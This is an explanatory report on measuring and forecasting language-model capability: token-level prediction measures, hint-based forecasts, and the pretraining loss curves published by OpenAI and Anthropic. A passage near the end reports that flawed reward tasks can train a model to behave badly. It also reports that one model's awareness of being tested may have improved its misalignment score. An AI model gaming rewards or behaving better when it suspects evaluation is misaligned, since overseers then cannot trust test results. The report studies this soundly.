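Patel and colleagues use more than a single loss. They give a model a problem and an expert's solution, and record the model's predictions for each token of the solution, given the tokens before it. This takes one pass through the text because the model doesn't write anything. The expert can be a person or another model, and unlike rBridge, the method doesn't need the expert's probabilities.

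Suppose the expert's solution to the pen problem is "Multiply 3 by 4 to get 12". The table shows invented predictions for three of its tokens.

| Expert's token | Model's predictions | Loss | Rank | Top-1 agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | Add 0.50, Multiply 0.30, First 0.20 | 1.20 | 2 | no | 1.03 |
| by | by 0.90, and 0.10 | 0.11 | 1 | yes | 0.33 |
| 12 | 7 0.60, 34 0.25, 12 0.15 | 1.90 | 3 | no | 0.94 |

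Rank is the position of the expert's token when we sort the model's predictions from most to least probable. Top-k agreement is the share of tokens for which the expert's choice is among the model's k most probable ones. Here, top-1 agreement is one in three and top-2 agreement is two in three. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, whatever the expert wrote:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

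The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Patel and colleagues divide it by the logarithm of the vocabulary size so that it ranges from 0 to 1.

These measures can distinguish models that have the same loss. Suppose another model also gives "12" a probability of 0.15 but spreads the rest evenly over 17 other tokens, with 0.05 each. Its loss on "12" is still 1.90, but the rank is 1 and the entropy is 2.83. This model spreads its probability widely and ranks the right answer first, while the model in the table gives a fairly high probability to a wrong one.

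Patel and colleagues use ten basic measures: loss, top-k agreement for four values of k, entropy, rank, reciprocal rank, and two measures of confidence in a wrong token. They average each in eight ways, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to tokens where the model is uncertain. In the pen problem, if "by" has a weight of 0.2 because it is common and the other two tokens have 0.9 each, top-1 agreement falls from 33% to 10%. They compute all 80 combinations over the last 1,000 tokens of every solution.

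### Ranking reasoning models

Patel and colleagues used these measures to rank 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models differed in their post-training, the further training that teaches a model to reason or follow instructions. The benchmarks were two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), a programming olympiad (USACO) and three sets of difficult knowledge questions (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA). Three strong open models wrote the expert solutions, and Patel and colleagues did not remove the incorrect ones.

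Each ranking method was chosen or trained on four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then tested on the other two benchmarks with all 18 models. This was repeated for every possible pair of test benchmarks. The table shows the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between each method's ranking and actual accuracy.

| Method | Mean | AIME | HMMT | USACO | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
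| Loss on web text | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| rBridge | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Best single measure | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Three measures combined | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| All 80 combined | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The last row is a weighted sum of all 80 measures. A program set the weights by learning which model in each pair scored higher. Top-1 agreement weighted towards rare tokens was chosen most often as the single measure. Almost every model predicts commas and common words well, so rare tokens, such as technical terms and key numbers, are more likely to separate strong models from weak ones.

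Loss on web text and rBridge are fixed in advance, while the other methods learn from known benchmark scores, which explains part of the other methods' advantage. Even when chosen using all the scores, the best single measure reaches only 0.62, so much of the gain comes from combining measures. About 11 models and four benchmarks provide at most 220 pairs for learning 80 weights, so it is encouraging that the combination works on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. With only one benchmark for training, the mean correlation dropped to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on the share of models used.

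Eighteen models is a small sample. If a proxy had no relation to accuracy, its rank correlation on one benchmark would have a standard error of about 0.24, so the difference between web loss and rBridge means little. Half of the models are built on Qwen3, and one of the three experts is a later Qwen model, so these models might agree with that expert partly because they write in a similar style. The comparison also doesn't include model size as a baseline, although size alone might rank such a varied group fairly well.

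### Choosing data and forecasting a training run

Patel and colleagues' other two experiments use mostly simpler, multiple-choice benchmarks. For the 25 corpora in the *DataDecide* testbed, they measured how well small models predicted reasoning written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The best measure picked the better corpus in more than 85% of pairs, using about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute. Comparing the small models' accuracy took about 10,000 times as much compute to match that result. rBridge, which had reached 80.8% in Koh and colleagues' own test on two of the benchmarks, did worse than the new measure at almost every compute budget.

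The best-performing measure was top-5 agreement weighted towards common tokens, almost the opposite of what worked for reasoning models. Very small models probably still differ in how well they predict common words, and few can predict rare ones. Patel and colleagues chose this measure after seeing how all 80 measures performed, so a developer choosing in advance should expect somewhat less accurate decisions.

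For forecasts along a training run, they fitted curves to OLMo-3-7B checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and tested them at 1.4 million steps. The table shows the errors, in percentage points, on five of the ten benchmarks and the average over all ten.

| Benchmark | Token-level measure | Loss on web text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
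| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The token-level measure was best on five of the ten benchmarks and had less than half the average error of either alternative. Patel and colleagues call these errors RMSEs, but each comes from a single checkpoint, so an error of 0.0 may be luck. The curves appear to use the measured loss and token-level value of the final checkpoint. A developer at step 80,000 would know only the planned compute and would have to forecast the final loss and token-level value.

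In a separate test, which did use the six reasoning benchmarks, the measures themselves were easy to forecast. Patel and colleagues used the first 350,000 steps to predict their values at about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of their range over training. But nobody has yet shown that these measures can be used to forecast a larger model's accuracy on written-out answers, or to choose training data for reasoning tasks.

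All these methods depend on good expert text. For tasks beyond current models, people would have to write the solutions, and Patel and colleagues haven't measured how much accuracy would fall with weaker experts.

### Giving small models part of the solution

Van Adrichem and colleagues also use expert solutions, but still measure accuracy. They show the model part of a solution as a hint and let it write the answer, so small models that would otherwise score almost zero solve some problems. On GSM8K, with half of the solution's words hidden, every model trained with at least 9×10^18 FLOPs scored above 7%. Without hints, models needed about a thousand times as much compute before their scores could be distinguished from noise.

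They fit one S-shaped curve to accuracy as a function of both scale and the amount of help, then used it to forecast the accuracy of a large model with no help. Across five model families, this reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. In one version, a stronger model influences each token as the small model writes. That version forecast the GSM8K score of the 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 points, rather than 13, using only models of up to 10^20 FLOPs.

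Hints help only models that are able to use them. On GSM8K, models trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12% even when given the whole worked solution except the final answer. The forecasts that rely on a stronger model also needed several training runs at most scales. With one run per scale, their average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

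## Does pretraining loss track the capability of the newest models?

Pretraining loss tracks only part of what the newest models can do. It is the evaluation loss of a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers now add a great deal of capability after pretraining, so two models with the same pretraining loss can have very different benchmark scores.

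### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies rarely publish the losses of their best models. OpenAI published losses on 22 November 2026 to support a proposal that developers agree on limits to loss until they can monitor their models well enough. Anthropic replied with its own figures on 4 December.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large amount of data. If so, a model's loss should be a good guide to its general ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both releases, lists Pachocki's other reasons for using loss: it sums up many abilities in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as easily as benchmarks do, and is available before the later stages of training begin. Loss might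 also give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. In terms of perplexity, this is a fall from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But the loss alone isn't enough to predict what those abilities will be. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI has in effect published the first stage of a two-stage prediction,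 the loss, without the second, which would predict capabilities from that loss.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's losses together with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the public index and estimates other models' scores relative to them. The table shows nine Anthropic models in order of loss.

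| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
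| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI measures loss on its own private code.

The seven models from 2026 rank in almost the same order on loss as on the index, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But newer models tend to be better on both measures, so release date would also rank them fairly well. The relation is less stable over longer periods. The index rose by 10.5 points between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with no change in loss. It then rose by about 10 points for every 0.01 fall in loss from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, and by less than 7 points for every 0.01 from Fable 5 to the November model.

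### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but gives three drawbacks of using it to set limits. One is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a good score. OpenAI's models show how much this can matter. The table gives each model's score on Anthropic's index and on Epoch AI's public one.

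| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on the public one. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below the two reasoning models, o1 and o3. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train those two to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

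Models with public weights allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so the two models have the same pretraining loss. DeepSeek released them less than a month apart, and R1 scores 139.7 on the public index, compared with 133.1 for V3.

Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy a lot without teaching the model many new facts. Suppose a base model solves a type of mathematics problem in 5% of its attempts, usually when it happens to write out the steps and check them. Reinforcement learning makes that behaviour more common, and the success rate might rise to 60%. The base model's loss doesn't reflect this improvement, because developers measured it before this training began. Measuring it again afterwards wouldn't help much, because the held-out text is ordinary code or prose, and a model that checks its own work better isn't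 necessarily better at predicting what other people wrote.

Longer reasoning raises accuracy without any change to the model. Suppose a model has to give the product of 47 and 86 immediately, and assigns the correct answer, 4042, a probability of only 5%. If it can first work out that 47 × 80 is 3760 and that 47 × 6 is 282, and has a 95% chance of getting each product and the final sum right, it reaches the correct answer about 86% of the time. But its loss on "4042" in a held-out text that contains only "47 × 86 = 4042" stays the same, because the text has no intermediate steps. Pachocki also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

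The size of this effect is hard to isolate in released models because they usually differ in training too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 Pro as a version of GPT-5 that thinks for longer and uses parallel computation while answering. On the public index, GPT-5 Pro scores 0.3 points more than GPT-5. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro is 3.0 points, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. These comparisons understate what reasoning contributes, since the standard versions already reason at length.

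The base model still matters. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Raschka also finds it striking how well OpenAI's losses still match the models' perceived performance. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that lower base-model perplexity improves the reasoning a model does without writing anything down. This makes sense, because a model predicting held-out text can't write anything down either. Loss should therefore be a better guide to what a model can do in a single step than to what it can do with thousands of tokens of reasoning. When Patel and colleagues measured loss on web text, it ranked reasoning models poorly.

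### How much does capability rise at a fixed loss?

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the most direct estimate by comparing how fast models improve with and without a change in base-model loss. The data cover 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov included every reasoning model with a public base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine.

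Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after all the models' training data ends, so no model could have seen it, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit

index = a + b × loss + c × release date

The index rises by c points per year among models with the same loss. The estimate of c is 6.9, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Two models with the same loss but released 18 months apart would therefore differ by about 10 points, half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

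Ivanov also estimated that the best open-weight reasoning models of this period improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So these models would have improved about half as fast if loss had not improved at all.

The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90, but the models span a hundredfold range of sizes, which makes a high R² easier to get. The release date also stands in for everything other than loss that changes over time. Better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are probably the most important of these changes, but developers may also have chosen pretraining data that helps on benchmarks without lowering the loss on Ivanov's texts. Small changes to the method hardly affected the estimate. Larger ones, such as using only one company's models, could change it more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error each time.

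Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to the leading closed models. OpenAI's history suggests that the share can be much higher for a while. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Over that period, the public index rose from 126 to 153. Lower loss can explain almost none of this gain, which most likely came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

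The timing of the gains fits this explanation. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist notes that the 2024 speed-up occurred in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025, when the rate of progress again roughly doubled. Nostalgebraist suggests that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Better pretraining could also be part of the cause for Anthropic, since its models' loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between February 2025 and April 2026.

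### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

The loss of OpenAI's models has recently been falling much faster. In an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham plotted the models' losses against their release dates and fitted two straight lines, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

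Under the basic scaling law, loss should fall more and more slowly if compute grows at a steady rate. A faster fall requires a sharp increase in compute, better methods or better data. Methods seem to matter a great deal at Anthropic. According to 机器之心, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOPs each, and many used far less. Kaplan argues that better algorithms now account for so much of the progress that loss is a much better indicator of a model's capability than training compute is.

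The decline in Anthropic's pretraining loss has sped up less clearly than the decline in OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at an annual rate of 0.022 from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November. Using the unreleased November model as the endpoint raises the second rate to 0.043 a year.

The break in OpenAI's curve might also be partly an artefact. The fit covers few models, and 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speed-up as about four to ten times. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the curve's shape. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this doubtful but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits having little held-out data.

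A change of tokenizer could have made progress before 2026 look slower than it was. OpenAI adopted a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected the losses for this. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, which would cancel out about two years of progress at the earlier rate. This wouldn't explain the steep fall in loss afterwards unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

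OpenAI's newer models may also train on more code, which would help them more on a test made of code than on other text. In Ivanov's open-weight models, losses on code and on other text were strongly correlated, so the extra code probably isn't the main explanation.

Even if the faster fall in loss is real, it doesn't show that capability is growing seven times as fast. METR's analysis found no speed-up of similar size in the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's scores on the public index rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while loss barely moved. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, they rose at about 13 points a year.

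One possible explanation is that post-training kept the index rising while loss was flat, and that lower loss has since accounted for more of the gains and post-training for less. A point on the index also does not correspond to a fixed change in loss, so there is no reason to expect the two rates to change in proportion.

The index may also have started to rise faster. Globaia, which charts the public index, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, up from 162.5 for Fable 5 in June. That rise of more than 11 points in five months is about twice the pace that Epoch AI found for the reasoning era. Globaia leaves open whether the jump is a one-off, and earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI updates the index.

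### What happens when developers have a reason to keep loss high?

The other two drawbacks Kaplan lists concern how developers would respond if they had to keep loss above some level. A proxy that predicts capability well can stop doing so once someone has a stake in its value.

Developers could easily make loss look worse without harming the finished model. Kaplan mentions several ways:

- They could change how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining. This step normally brings loss down, and later training could make up for what the model missed.
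- They could add other training objectives, or switch to methods such as text diffusion, which don't train the model on ordinary next-token prediction.
- They could let the format of the held-out text drift away from that of the training data, so that the model finds it unfamiliar.

In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but it could otherwise be extremely capable. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by making it worse. But a developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results to get a lower score on a capability index, and Kaplan thinks auditors would be more likely to catch that.

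These examples also matter for ordinary scaling research, because two companies that aren't trying to mislead anyone may still differ in how they finish pretraining or format their data. Their losses could then differ for reasons unrelated to capability, even on the same text and after correcting for the tokenizer.

The remaining drawback Kaplan raises is that developers would shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They could start from a smaller base model and train it much more afterwards, or even move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, where the base model's loss wouldn't reflect it. Pretraining loss would then account for less and less of a model's capability.

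Kaplan argues that such models might also behave worse, because a flaw in how one task rewards the model can train it to behave badly, and Anthropic uses thousands of these tasks. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misaligned behaviour was less common in those with stronger base models. Scores, where lower is better, ran from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which could have improved its score.

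### Why developers seldom report answer log-probability or the Brier score

Developers usually report the share of tasks that a new model solves after reasoning at length. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the AIME mathematics competition and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, both at a high reasoning setting. Neither test has the answer options needed to compute a Brier score, and the log-probability of the answer would depend heavily on how the reference solution is worded.

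GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so both measures are possible in principle. But the model reasons before it chooses, and the probability of its answer depends on what it wrote along the way:

p(answer) = Σ p(reasoning) × p(answer given that reasoning)

The sum includes every chain of reasoning the model could produce, and there are far too many to add up. A developer can only estimate the sum by running the model on the question repeatedly.

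A model may also be nearly certain of its answer by the end of its reasoning, in which case the probabilities add little information beyond accuracy. Suppose it reaches the correct option in eight of ten attempts and the same wrong option in the other two, each time giving its choice a probability of 99%. The average probability of the correct option is then 0.79, almost the same as the 80% success rate, and the average Brier score is 0.39, about twice the error rate.

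The developer could avoid this by scoring the base model's answers without any reasoning. The resulting log-probability or Brier score might vary smoothly with scale, as it does for small models, but it would leave out the same later gains as pretraining loss. Outsiders mostly can't calculate these scores, since companies keep their best base models private.
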